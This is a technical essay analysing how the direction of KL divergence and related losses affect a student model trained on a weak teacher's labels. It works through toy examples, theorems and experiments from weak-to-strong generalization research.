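Suppose a teacher classifies ten photographs as showing a truck or a car. All ten show trucks, and the teacher is right about nine and confidently wrong about the tenth. The student cannot distinguish the photographs, so it must give all ten the same probability of showing a truck. It trains only on the teacher's probabilities.

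### The student's best single answer

Call the teacher's ten distributions p₁ to p₁₀ and the student's single distribution q. Training minimises the average of the ten divergences.

Under forward KL, the student can change only the term −Σ p̄ log q in that average, where p̄ is the arithmetic mean of the teacher's distributions. This cross-entropy is lowest at q = p̄, so the student averages the teacher's probabilities.

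Under reverse KL, the average loss is Σ q log q − Σ q m, where m is the average of log pᵢ for each answer. Let g be e^m, rescaled to sum to 1, which makes it the geometric mean of the teacher's distributions. The loss equals KL(q‖g) plus a constant, so it is lowest at q = g. With two answers, the rescaling drops out of their ratio, which leaves

logit q = average of logit pᵢ.

The student averages the teacher's log-odds.

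For α between 0 and 1, minimising the average alpha-divergence means maximising Σ S q^(1−α), where S is the average of pᵢ^α for each answer. The student's probabilities must sum to 1, so at the maximum the slope, (1−α) S q^(−α), is the same for every answer. Therefore

q ∝ (average of pᵢ^α)^(1/α).

This is a power mean of order α, rescaled to sum to 1. It equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as α goes to 0. The same formula holds for α above 1.

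Statisticians know these results from opinion pooling, the problem of merging several experts' forecasts into one. Here the ten labels take the place of ten experts. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, credit the general version to a 2007 paper by Amari, which Nielsen (2008) summarises in *α-centroids and α-barycenters of probability measures*. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) writes the average loss, in either direction, as the divergence between the candidate and the relevant mean, plus a term that doesn't depend on the candidate. Training the student on the ten labels is therefore the same as training it on their mean alone, and the direction of KL determines which kind of mean that is.

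### A confident teacher and a hesitant one

The table gives the student's probability of "truck" after training on each of two teachers. The confident teacher gives "truck" a probability of 0.999 on nine photographs and 0.001 on the tenth. The hesitant teacher gives it 0.7 on nine and 0.0001 on the tenth.

| Divergence | Confident teacher | Hesitant teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared (α = 2) | 0.750 | 0.610 |
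| Forward KL (α = 1) | 0.899 | 0.630 |
| Hellinger (α = ½) | 0.980 | 0.618 |
| Reverse KL (α = 0) | 0.996 | 0.460 |

With the confident teacher, reverse KL almost erases the mistake. Nine labels have log-odds of 6.9 and one has log-odds of −6.9, so the student learns their average, 5.5, which is a probability of 0.996. Forward KL instead turns the teacher's 10% error rate into 10% doubt about every photograph. Both students answer "truck" all ten times, so counting only correct answers would show no difference between them.

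The reverse-KL student's extra certainty helps only because the tenth photograph shows a truck. That student's log loss is 0.004, compared with 0.106 for the forward-KL student. If the tenth photograph had shown a car, the teacher would have been right about all ten, and the average log losses would be 0.56 for reverse KL and 0.33 for forward KL. The teacher's ten probabilities are the same in both cases, so reverse KL discards a rare exception as readily as a rare mistake.

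With the hesitant teacher, reverse KL gives the wrong answer. The nine correct labels have log-odds of only 0.85 each, and their total of 7.6 is too small to offset the one mistake, at −9.2. The student therefore calls all ten photographs cars, even though the teacher was right about nine. Under forward KL and Hellinger, the student still rates "truck" as more likely.

The nine correct labels would each need a probability of at least 0.736 to outweigh that mistake under reverse KL, compared with at least 0.556 under forward KL.

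### How far one label can pull the student

A probability can't fall below zero, so one label can lower an average of ten probabilities by at most a tenth. Log-odds have no such floor. If the hesitant teacher becomes more and more certain of its one mistake, the student's probability of "truck" changes as follows:

| Teacher's probability of "truck" on the tenth photograph | Forward KL | Hellinger | Reverse KL |
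|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.518 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.630 | 0.618 | 0.460 |
| 1 in a million | 0.630 | 0.617 | 0.350 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.630 | 0.617 | 0.213 |

The reverse-KL student changes its answer once the teacher assigns the mistake a probability above about 99.95%. The Hellinger student hardly changes, even though it did nearly as well as the reverse-KL student with the confident teacher. On these two examples, Hellinger is the safest of the four divergences.

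Some forecasters regard this sensitivity as a strength. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends geometric pooling partly because it takes experts seriously when they give an outcome a low probability. If one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5, *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calculates a geometric pool of about 0.03. The ordinary average is 0.25. The lower figure makes sense if the first forecaster knows something that rules the event out and the second is only guessing.

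A weak teacher may have no such knowledge. *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion* (2014) explains that when a model multiplies its experts' probabilities, each expert has a "veto", so one that is overconfident and wrong can spoil the combined prediction. A geometric mean also multiplies the probabilities before taking the root, and Razafindralambo and colleagues call the geometric rule "pessimistic (and even dictatorial)" for the same reason.

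With three or more possible answers, a reverse-KL student can give the highest probability to an answer that the teacher never ranked first. Suppose the teacher gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.0001 and 0.0999 on half of a group of inputs, and swaps the figures for A and B on the other half. A forward-KL student splits most of its probability evenly between A and B. A reverse-KL student gives C a probability of 0.84, because C is the only answer whose probability under the teacher is never close to zero.

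### A better loss with worse answers

Razafindralambo and colleagues also prove that, for any α from 0 to 1, the pooled distribution gives each answer a log-probability at least as high as the average of the separate distributions' log-probabilities. This guarantee, which can fail outside that range, seems to favour every divergence from reverse to forward KL. For the ten trucks, it means that the student's log loss can't be worse than the teacher's.

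The hesitant teacher has an average log loss of 1.24, most of it from the one mistake. The forward-KL student's log loss is 0.46 and the reverse-KL student's is 0.78. By this measure, the reverse-KL student improves on its weak teacher, but its accuracy is zero, compared with the teacher's 90%. Its log loss is lower because it replaces one disastrous prediction with ten slightly wrong ones. Experiments with weak teachers therefore need to report accuracy as well as loss.

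### The price of staying undecided

The two directions also differ in how much they penalize a student for staying undecided. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph a 0.001 probability of "truck" and the student gives it 0.5. The loss is about 0.69 nats (the units that natural logarithms produce) under forward KL and 2.76 under reverse KL. If the student stays at 0.5, its forward KL loss can never exceed log 2, or about 0.693, but its reverse KL loss grows without limit as the teacher becomes more certain, reaching 6.21 when the teacher's probability of "truck" is one in a million.

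This explains both results for reverse KL. When the teacher is confident on every photograph, a student at 50% has a loss of 2.76 on each one. If the student moves to 99.6%, its loss falls almost to zero on nine photographs and rises to 6.85 on the tenth, so the average falls to 0.69.

When the teacher is hesitant, a student at 50% loses about 0.09 under reverse KL on each of the nine correct labels, or 0.78 in total, but it loses 3.91 on the mistake alone. The student can therefore reduce its total loss by moving a little towards "car". Under forward KL, it loses 0.74 on the nine correct labels and 0.69 on the mistake, and the nine labels together still determine the answer.

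### When confidence is a good guide

With two possible answers, reverse KL therefore favors the answer with the larger total log-odds. Correct labels outweigh a confident mistake if they are more numerous and about as confident, but a single mistake can outweigh them if they have low confidence.

Reverse KL therefore does make the student rely most on the teacher's confident predictions, as Yao and colleagues want. Suppose the teacher gives "truck", the correct label, a probability of 0.999 for three of the ten photographs and is hesitantly wrong about the other seven, giving it 0.2. Forward KL gives the student a probability of 0.44 for "truck", which is wrong. Reverse KL gives it 0.75, so the student labels all ten photographs correctly even though the teacher was right about only three.

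With the hesitant teacher, the same weighting makes the student worse. If every label has the same confidence, the student's top answer is always the same under either divergence, and reverse KL only gives that answer a higher probability.

### Reverse cross-entropy

Reverse cross-entropy, −Σ q log p, is reverse KL without its entropy term. Averaged over the ten photographs, it becomes Σ q c, where c is the average of −log pᵢ for each answer. This is linear in q, so moving probability from the answer with the higher c to the one with the lower c always reduces the loss at the same rate. The loss is therefore lowest when the student puts all its probability on the answer with the lower c. Minimising reverse KL also gives that answer the most probability, because the lowest c means the highest geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities.

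With the confident teacher, c is 0.69 for "truck" and 6.22 for "car", so the ideal student is completely certain of "truck". With the hesitant teacher, c is 1.24 for "truck" and 1.08 for "car", so the ideal student is completely certain of "car".

*Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) introduced reverse cross-entropy as a defence against wrong labels. Each label gave every answer but one a probability of zero, and log 0 is infinite, so the paper replaced it with a negative constant, A. The loss for a label y is then −A(1 − q_y), a multiple of the plain probability loss at the α = 0 end of the alpha family. The constant also limits each label's influence, so no single mistake can outweigh several correct labels.

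They prove that this loss tolerates a lot of random error. With K possible answers, the loss for an input, summed over all K possible labels, is −(K−1)A whatever the student predicts. Labels that are wrong at random with frequency η therefore add a constant to the expected loss and multiply the rest by 1 − ηK/(K−1). As long as that factor is positive, the best student on the noisy labels is also the best on the true ones. The factor is positive when η is below 1 − 1/K, which is when the right answer is still more common than each wrong one. With ten answers, just under 90% of the labels can be wrong.

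If all of a teacher's soft labels on a task with two answers are shrunk towards 50% by the same factor, the teacher becomes less sure, but the best student under reverse cross-entropy stays the same. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. Under forward KL, the student's probabilities would shrink towards 50% along with the labels.

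The proof assumes that the original labels are almost certain, as the confident teacher's are. All ten labels then remain equally strong after shrinking, so the majority still wins. Shrinking does change the result for the hesitant teacher. Moving every probability halfway to 50% turns 0.7 into 0.6 and 0.0001 into 0.25. "Truck" now wins under both reverse cross-entropy and reverse KL, and reverse KL gives it a probability of 0.563. An engineer who worries about rare, extreme mistakes could therefore soften the teacher's probabilities before using reverse KL.

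Xu and colleagues also propose a loss that might handle the hesitant teacher better. It uses reverse cross-entropy for labels on which the teacher's confidence is below a threshold and ordinary cross-entropy for the others. If the threshold is between the teacher's confidence on the nine hesitant labels and its confidence on the mistake, the best student gives "truck" a probability of 0.869, well above any figure in the table for that teacher. Reverse cross-entropy adds up the nine weak preferences at full strength, while ordinary cross-entropy limits the mistake's influence. The confident teacher's labels would all be above such a threshold, so only ordinary cross-entropy would apply and the student's probability for "truck" would return to 0.899.

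### Systematic errors

This protection works only when mistakes are a minority among the inputs the student treats alike. A weak teacher's errors often have a common cause, such as trucks photographed from behind, and may outnumber the correct labels in a group. Suppose the confident teacher calls six of the ten trucks cars. The forward-KL student gives "car" a probability of 0.60, the Hellinger student 0.68 and the reverse-KL student 0.80. The ideal student under reverse cross-entropy gives it a probability of 1. The last three objectives strengthen this common mistake through the same property that removed an isolated one, while forward KL leaves the student with more doubt.

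### When the student can tell the inputs apart

A more capable student may notice something that distinguishes the tenth photograph, and it then averages over smaller groups. If it can narrow the teacher's confident mistake down to a group of three, the other two labels are correct, and the optimal probability for "truck" in that group is 0.67 under forward KL and 0.91 under reverse KL. In a group of two, it is 0.5 under both. If the student can single out the tenth photograph, every divergence is minimized at the teacher's 0.001, so the student copies the mistake in full.

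*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) builds a theory on the same idea without referring to the direction of KL. A student corrects its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making more errors elsewhere. For this to happen, wrongly labelled inputs must have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same sentence, and the student must usually give neighbours the same answer.

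One of their examples is a teacher that calls any review containing "incredible" positive and any containing "horrible" negative. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly, including its errors, by ignoring every other word. Lang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on a pretrained model's representation of each review, and this classifier did better than the rule. The pretrained representation places reviews with similar meanings close together, so the classifier could not easily treat a mislabelled review differently from its neighbours.

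The pattern of errors can therefore matter as much as their number. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, created several sets of labels with the same error rate as a weak model's but with errors on different examples. When they flipped labels at random, the student often kept improving throughout training and did not learn the errors. When they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, it learned the errors much faster, since length is easy to detect. A real weak model's errors fell between these two cases, and the student often improved at first before it began to copy them.

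They also tested what happens when copying the teacher is trivial, by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak model's answer and asked the student what it thought. On the original tasks, students trained with cross-entropy closed about 20% of the performance gap between their weak teacher and a strong model trained on true labels. When the prompt included the teacher's answer, they closed 0.2%.

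## What the theorems on weak teachers and strong students prove

Yao and colleagues support reverse KL with a theorem as well as experiments. Under certain assumptions, a student trained with reverse KL has a lower loss than its weak teacher, by at least the misfit, which is the divergence that remains between student and teacher after training. The theorem sets no condition on the teacher, which may be confidently wrong about any number of inputs. If its assumptions held for language models, the theorem would be the best argument for using reverse KL with weak teachers.

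### Squared error and a right angle

The first result of this kind used squared error, which is the same in both directions. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied students that predict a number. A pretrained network turns each input into a list of features and stays fixed, while training adjusts a final layer that turns the features into a prediction. The functions the student can express this way form its class. Charikar and colleagues assume that the class contains the truth and that it is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Linear final layers form a convex class. With mean squared differences throughout, they prove that

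student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

The trained student is the member of the class nearest to the teacher. The teacher, the student and the truth form a triangle. Because the class is convex, a small step from the student towards the truth stays inside the class, so it cannot bring the student closer to the teacher. The angle at the student is therefore at least a right angle, and by Pythagoras the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

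Suppose the truth is 0.9, the teacher predicts 0.2 and the student can express only values from 0.6 to 0.95. Training moves the student to 0.6, the closest it can get to the teacher's prediction. The student's squared error is then 0.09, the teacher's is 0.49, and the misfit, which is the squared difference between their predictions, is 0.16. The theorem holds here because the student's error is no more than the teacher's error minus the misfit (0.09 ≤ 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33).

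The result is attractive because researchers can measure the misfit without true labels. But if the truth were 0.3, the misfit would still be 0.16, while the student's error would be 0.09 and the teacher's only 0.01. The student would be worse than its teacher because its class would no longer contain the truth. A large misfit is therefore evidence of improvement only if researchers have some other reason to believe that the student can express the truth.

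### The version for KL divergence

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, and Yao and colleagues independently extended the result to classification. Write r for the true probabilities, p for the teacher's and q for the student's. If the student minimises reverse KL over a convex class that contains r, then, averaged over inputs,

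KL(r‖q) ≤ KL(r‖p) − KL(q‖p).

KL(r‖q) is the student's log loss minus a constant that doesn't depend on the model, so the theorem guarantees that ordinary log loss falls. The last term is the misfit, measured by reverse KL.

The proof starts from an identity that anyone can check by expanding the logarithms:

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + KL(q‖p) + Σ (r − q) log(q/p).

The theorem follows if the last sum is not negative on average. That sum is the rate at which reverse KL changes as the student takes a small step towards the truth. The student has the lowest reverse KL in its class, and the step stays inside the class, so the rate cannot be negative. Mulgund and Pabbaraju get the same result from a generalised Pythagorean inequality that holds for all Bregman divergences, including squared error and KL.

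When the truth is 0.9, the teacher is at 0.2 and the student is limited to 0.6–0.95, reverse KL again takes the student to 0.6. The student's error, KL(r‖q), is 0.226, the teacher's error, KL(r‖p), is 1.146, and the misfit between student and teacher, KL(q‖p), is 0.382. The theorem holds because the student's error is no more than the teacher's error minus the misfit (0.226 ≤ 1.146 − 0.382 = 0.764).

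Forward KL also moves the student to 0.6, because both divergences grow as the student moves away from 0.2. The student improves on its teacher because it cannot express a probability below 0.6. If it could express 0.2, it would copy the teacher under either divergence, and the misfit and the gain would be zero. Mulgund and Pabbaraju make the same point about any teacher that lies within the student's class.

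### Forward KL has a guarantee too

Under the same assumptions, a student trained with forward KL can't have a higher log loss than its teacher either, although Yao and colleagues present the theorem as a unique advantage of reverse KL. Here r, p and q are the probabilities given by the truth, the teacher and the student. Moving the student a small step towards the truth changes forward KL at a rate of 1 − Σ rp/q, averaged over inputs. This rate can't be negative at the optimum, so Σ rp/q averages at most 1. The fall in log loss from teacher to student is minus the average of log(p/q) over answers drawn from the truth. An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, which here is at most log 1 = 0, so the fall is never negative.

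In the example, Σ rp/q is 0.5, which guarantees a fall of at least 0.69. The actual fall is 0.92.

Under reverse KL, a researcher who trusts the assumptions can measure the misfit and know that the student's gain is at least that large. Forward KL gives no minimum gain that can be calculated without knowing the truth, and its misfit can be larger than the gain. If the teacher gives a probability of 0.4, the true probability is 0.99, and the student can express only probabilities from 0.99 to 0.999, the student's log loss is 0.86 lower than the teacher's, but the forward misfit is 2.09.

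The theorem guarantees a minimum gain under reverse KL, but forward KL can gain more. The student that had to give all ten truck photographs the same probability has a convex class that contains the truth. With the hesitant teacher, its log loss was 0.47 below the teacher's under reverse KL, exactly equal to the misfit, and 0.78 below under forward KL. The theorem holds even though the reverse-KL student got every photograph wrong because, as Mulgund and Pabbaraju acknowledge, it concerns log loss and not accuracy.

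Yao and colleagues also extend the theorem to reverse cross-entropy. Their bound on the student's log loss is half the teacher's log loss, minus half the misfit, plus log k, where k is the number of possible answers. This bound is wrong as stated, because the proof gives an entropy term the wrong sign. For example, if the hesitant teacher's student can express any probability from 0.01 to 0.99 and the true probability is 0.99, minimizing reverse cross-entropy moves the student to 0.01. Its log loss there is 4.56, but the bound allows at most 0.80.

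### When the student can only nearly express the truth

Yao and colleagues also prove a version for a finite number of examples and a student that cannot quite express the truth. This version adds error terms that shrink as the number of examples grows, and another term that grows with √ε, where ε is the divergence between the truth and the best student in the class.

The √ε term can easily exceed any gain. Suppose ε is 0.01 and no model gives any answer a probability below one in a thousand, the floor in the experiments. Even with a tighter final step than the one in the proof, the term can reach 0.98. On a question with two answers, a student that always gives each answer 50% has a log loss of only 0.69. Real students may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

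### Softmax heads are not convex

Classifiers normally end in a softmax head, a linear layer whose outputs the softmax turns into probabilities. The theorem needs to average the probabilities of two heads, but unlike averaging their weights, this usually does not give another softmax head.

In a simple example, two kinds of question, A and B, are equally common, and "yes" is right half the time for each. The student's head has one weight, w, and its log-odds for "yes" are w on A and 3w on B. A head with w = 0 gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 on both kinds, and one with w = 4 gives it 0.98 on A and almost 1 on B. The average of the two heads is 0.74 on A and 0.75 on B. A single head that gives 0.74 on A must give 0.96 on B, so the average is outside the class of such heads.

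Now suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on A and 0.50 on B. It is overconfident on A, but its probability on B is correct. The student can match the true probabilities exactly by setting w = 0. The last column shows each model's excess log loss, KL(r‖q), averaged over the two kinds of question.

| | "Yes" on A | "Yes" on B | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
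| Teacher | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Forward KL, one head | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Reverse KL, one head | 0.95 | 0.9998 | 2.18 |
| Forward KL, mixture of heads | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Reverse KL, mixture of heads | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

With one head, the best student under reverse KL is far worse than its teacher. A student that gave A a probability of 0.5 would have a divergence of 0.83. Matching the teacher on A pushes the student's probability on B close to 0 or 1, but the resulting divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69, because the teacher's probability on B is 0.5. Minimizing reverse KL therefore produces a student that copies the teacher's error on A and makes an extreme error on B.

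Training might not find this solution, because gradient descent starting from w = 0 would stop at a local minimum near w = 0.37, where the student gives 0.59 and 0.75 and does better than its teacher. The example shows that the guarantee can fail for softmax heads, but not how often it fails.

### Mixtures of heads

Mulgund and Pabbaraju restore convexity by giving the student many heads and averaging their probabilities with learned weights. In the example, mixing heads brings the reverse-KL student to 0.81 on A and 0.75 on B. Its log loss is 0.22 below the teacher's, which is more than the misfit of 0.13, as the theorem requires. A student trained with forward KL and the same mixture does better still.

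Expressing every possible average could take as many heads as there are inputs, plus one. Mulgund and Pabbaraju prove that k heads are enough if the theorem includes an error term that shrinks like 1/√k for two possible answers and like √(c/k) for c answers. Their proof also requires that the heads' probabilities not be too close to zero or one, which an engineer can ensure by penalising large weights.

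The experiments tested the method with 100 heads. In synthetic tasks, where the truth could be made nearly expressible, the gain was close to the misfit, though the results were noisier with 100 possible answers. In four language tasks, the smallest GPT-2 model taught three larger ones, and every student had a lower test loss than its teacher. Larger students had a larger misfit and a lower test loss.

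However, the gains on the language tasks were smaller than the misfit, when under the theorem without its error terms they should be at least as large. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this shortfall to students that could not represent the truth. Even students trained on true labels had a substantial test loss. When the researchers measured losses against those students' predictions instead of the true labels, the gain matched the misfit more closely. This result supports the geometry behind the theorem, but the substitution ensures that the student can represent the truth, which isn't guaranteed when people use a weak teacher for their own task.

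Increasing the number of heads from 1 to 100 brought the misfit and the gain closer together on every dataset except ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 image categories, so even with 100 heads √(c/k) is about 3.2 and the theorem's guarantee is weak. Mulgund and Pabbaraju did not train the same mixtures with forward KL, so their experiments test the predicted link between misfit and gain but not whether reverse KL is the better choice.

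### A mirror result for forward KL

An ordinary softmax head is convex in its weights, and this gives forward KL a guarantee of its own. Let h be the features of an input, and let the student's log-probability for answer i be wᵢ·h minus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. At the minimum of forward KL, the gradient for every weight is zero, so

average of (pᵢ − qᵢ)h = 0 for every answer i.

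The student's probabilities therefore have the same feature-weighted averages as the teacher's, a condition known as moment matching. Suppose the truth is another head of the same kind, with weights vᵢ. Then log(qᵢ/rᵢ) is (wᵢ − vᵢ)·h plus a number that is the same for every answer. The identity used for reverse KL, with teacher and truth exchanged, gives

KL(p‖r) = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖r) + Σ (p − q) log(q/r).

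The last sum averages to zero. Moment matching removes the part that depends on the features, and the rest disappears because p and q both sum to 1. So, averaged over inputs,

KL(q‖r) = KL(p‖r) − KL(p‖q).

The student's divergence from the truth is smaller than the teacher's by exactly the forward misfit. In the example with questions A and B, the teacher's divergence is 0.247 and the misfit is 0.227, so the one-head student's divergence is 0.020.

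This result measures the divergence between the student q and the truth r as KL(q‖r), whereas ordinary log loss corresponds to KL(r‖q). The difference matters most when every question has one definite answer. The truth then gives every other answer zero probability, so KL(q‖r) is infinite for any softmax student and the guarantee is vacuous. Such a truth is also outside the student's class.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, report a similar pattern in synthetic regression tasks, where they normalised the models' outputs to compare them by KL. With forward KL, the improvement in KL(student‖truth) was close to the forward misfit. They also prove a forward version of their reverse-KL result for that setting, with an additional assumption.

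The guarantees for the two directions cover different student classes and use different measures of error. Reverse KL guarantees a minimum improvement in log loss if the student's class is convex in probabilities. For forward KL with a linear softmax head, the improvement in KL(student‖truth) is known exactly. Both results require fixed features. Full fine-tuning changes the features and generally satisfies neither form of convexity.

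### Averaging over many possible teachers

Xu and colleagues remove both the convexity condition and the condition that the student can express the truth. Instead of analysing one teacher and one student, they average over all the pairs that random training data and starting weights could produce. In return, their inequality has an extra term:

student's log loss ≤ teacher's log loss − misfit + residual.

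The misfit is again reverse KL, and all the terms are averages over those pairs.

The residual disappears when the student equals a particular average of the teachers that could have produced it. This average, G, is the distribution obtained by averaging those teachers' log-probabilities and rescaling the result. Xu and colleagues call it the "posterior mean" teacher, because it averages the teachers that remain possible once the student is known. Over these teachers, the average of KL(r‖p) is KL(r‖G) + V, where V measures how much the teachers vary, and the average of KL(q‖p) is KL(q‖G) + V. If the student equals G, the second average is V, and subtracting it from the first leaves KL(r‖q), so the average gain equals the average misfit exactly.

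For example, suppose training is equally likely to produce a teacher that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 or one that gives it 0.5. In both cases the student gives it 0.75, the probability whose log-odds are the average of the two teachers' log-odds. The teachers' average log loss is 0.40 and the student's is 0.29. The gain, 0.11, equals the misfit. If both teachers gave the right answer 0.2, the student would give it 0.2 too and gain nothing. This kind of student removes errors that vary from one teacher to another but keeps errors that they all share.

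Xu and colleagues show that the residual is at most the product of two typical distances, one between the student's probabilities and the truth, and the other between the student's log-probabilities and those of the posterior mean teacher. Calculating this limit requires knowing the truth and how training varies, so an engineer can't use it to predict whether a particular student will improve. If training could produce only one teacher, the posterior mean would be that teacher. A student that matched it would gain nothing, and one that departed from it would have a residual that might cancel the gain.

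The student size needed for the residual to vanish is known only for an example with squared error. In that example, the teacher is a linear model whose weights vary randomly with variance B. The student has many fixed random features and learns a final layer from n of the teacher's labels. Xu and colleagues let the student's number of features grow much faster than the teacher's number of weights, and let the ratio of n to the teacher's number of weights approach γ, with γ below 1. The residual then goes to zero and the misfit approaches B(1 − γ), so the student must do better than the teacher.

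With γ = ¼, the gain is 0.75B. It rises towards B as γ falls, so the student gains more by learning from fewer labels. This happens only because, in this limit, almost everything the teacher predicts is random variation, and the student benefits from not learning it. The same explanation does not apply to a weak language model that makes the same factual mistake in every training run.

Their experiments also suggest that random variation isn't the main problem in practice. They trained several weak teachers on separate subsets of data and averaged the teachers' log-probabilities to approximate the posterior mean. Students of the averaged teachers had lower test losses than students of single teachers. But most of the students' remaining loss on Amazon product reviews was bias, the error that persists across runs, rather than variance.

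### Reverse cross-entropy and low entropy

Xu and colleagues also split the misfit into reverse cross-entropy minus the student's entropy, H(q), which turns their inequality into

student's log loss ≤ teacher's log loss − reverse cross-entropy + H(q) + residual.

They conclude that a student with lower entropy is more likely to outperform its teacher. But entropy can't fall without something else changing too. Suppose a weak teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, and the student becomes nearly certain of a wrong answer and gives the right one 0.001. The student's entropy is now almost zero, but its log loss is 6.9, compared with the teacher's 1.6. The inequality still holds because the residual is large. Low entropy helps a student when it is right, but the formula doesn't show whether it is right.

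The case for training with reverse cross-entropy has a similar gap. Xu and colleagues point out that when success is measured by log loss, the student is the first argument of the misfit, so reverse cross-entropy seems the natural objective. They conjecture that minimising reverse cross-entropy also shrinks the residual, but they have no proof for KL. Their second inequality pairs forward misfit with KL(student‖truth), as the mirror result does, and has its own residual.

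### A perfect fit removes the gain

Other theorems limit how far the student's loss can be from the teacher's in either direction. Yao and colleagues prove in the *Capabilities and Limitations* paper that

teacher's error − C√misfit ≤ student's error ≤ teacher's error + C√misfit,

where error is KL from the truth and the misfit is forward KL. The later paper on reverse KL proves the same for reverse misfit. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, extend the result to f-divergences in general, including Hellinger, Jensen-Shannon and chi-squared. Neither the class nor the truth has to meet any special condition, though the constant C depends on the smallest probability the models can give.

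A student with zero misfit copies its teacher exactly, so it has the same error. The bounds also limit how much the errors can differ when the student fits its teacher almost perfectly, but this limit is very loose. If the smallest probability is one in a thousand, even the tighter constant for the lower bound is about 1,414. A misfit of 0.01 then allows the student's error to be as much as 141 below the teacher's, although always answering 50% on a two-answer question gives an error of only 0.69.

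The corresponding bound on calibration is more useful. For questions with two answers, Yao and colleagues show that the calibration errors of student and teacher differ by at most √(1 − e^(−misfit)), where misfit is measured by the forward divergence. If the misfit is 0.01, the two errors differ by at most 0.10. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated teacher will therefore be badly calibrated too.

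With more data, a flexible student can approach its teacher's predictions on new inputs as well as on the training set. Yao, Xu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a perfect fit to the labels, the student performs only as well as the teacher. Training for longer on limited data can leave the student worse than its teacher. When Yao, Yang and colleagues used GPT-2-Base to teach larger models with forward KL, the students' accuracy fell as they trained for more epochs. GPT-2-XL, the largest student, eventually fell below its teacher's accuracy of 90.95%.

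## Experiments with weak supervisors and corrupted labels

Most guarantees for weak teachers do not cover fine-tuning all of a language model's weights. Researchers have therefore trained strong models on weak labels with different losses and measured what the students learn. Some used a real weak model's labels unchanged, and others deliberately corrupted them further.

### The basic experiment

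Burns and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on true labels, to see how well it could have done. They then calculated how much of the gap the student had closed:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (copy trained on true labels − teacher).

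If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's 75% and the copy's 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would also have an accuracy of 60% and so recover none of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the basic loss was cross-entropy, which is equivalent to forward KL. Students nearly always did better than their teachers. On 22 language tasks, they typically recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Students did much worse at predicting which ChatGPT responses people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10%.

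The students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. In many cases they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have repeated some errors. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires true labels. Collecting more weak labels can make the problem worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

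Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting another model's errors from limited data. These students were all trained with forward KL, so a student can avoid copying some of its teacher's errors without reverse KL.

### Letting the student keep its own answer

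Burns and colleagues also tried an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own predictions. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the loss is

(1 − w) × cross-entropy on the teacher's label + w × cross-entropy on the student's current answer.

The second term treats the student's currently preferred answer as certain. EleutherAI's *weak to strong*, a report on experiments with openly available models, points out that adding this term is the same as training on a blend of the teacher's label and the student's answer.

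Suppose a teacher gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.999, and the student initially favours the right one. If w is ½, the blended label gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.4995, so the student moves towards even odds but still favours the right answer. If w is 0.2, the blended label gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.80, so the student switches to it. The second term then reinforces the error, and the student ends up slightly more certain of it than the teacher.

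(These figures assume that the student's answer changes at exactly 50%. EleutherAI used the median of the student's recent predictions as the cut-off.)

Forward and reverse KL are both minimized when the student copies the teacher exactly, but the confidence loss has a different optimum. With w = ½, a student can keep its own answer, right or wrong, however long it trains. The method therefore depends on the student being right more often than the teacher when they disagree.

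For the weakest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students also repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes, direct evidence that they were rejecting errors and not merely becoming more confident. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary cross-entropy.

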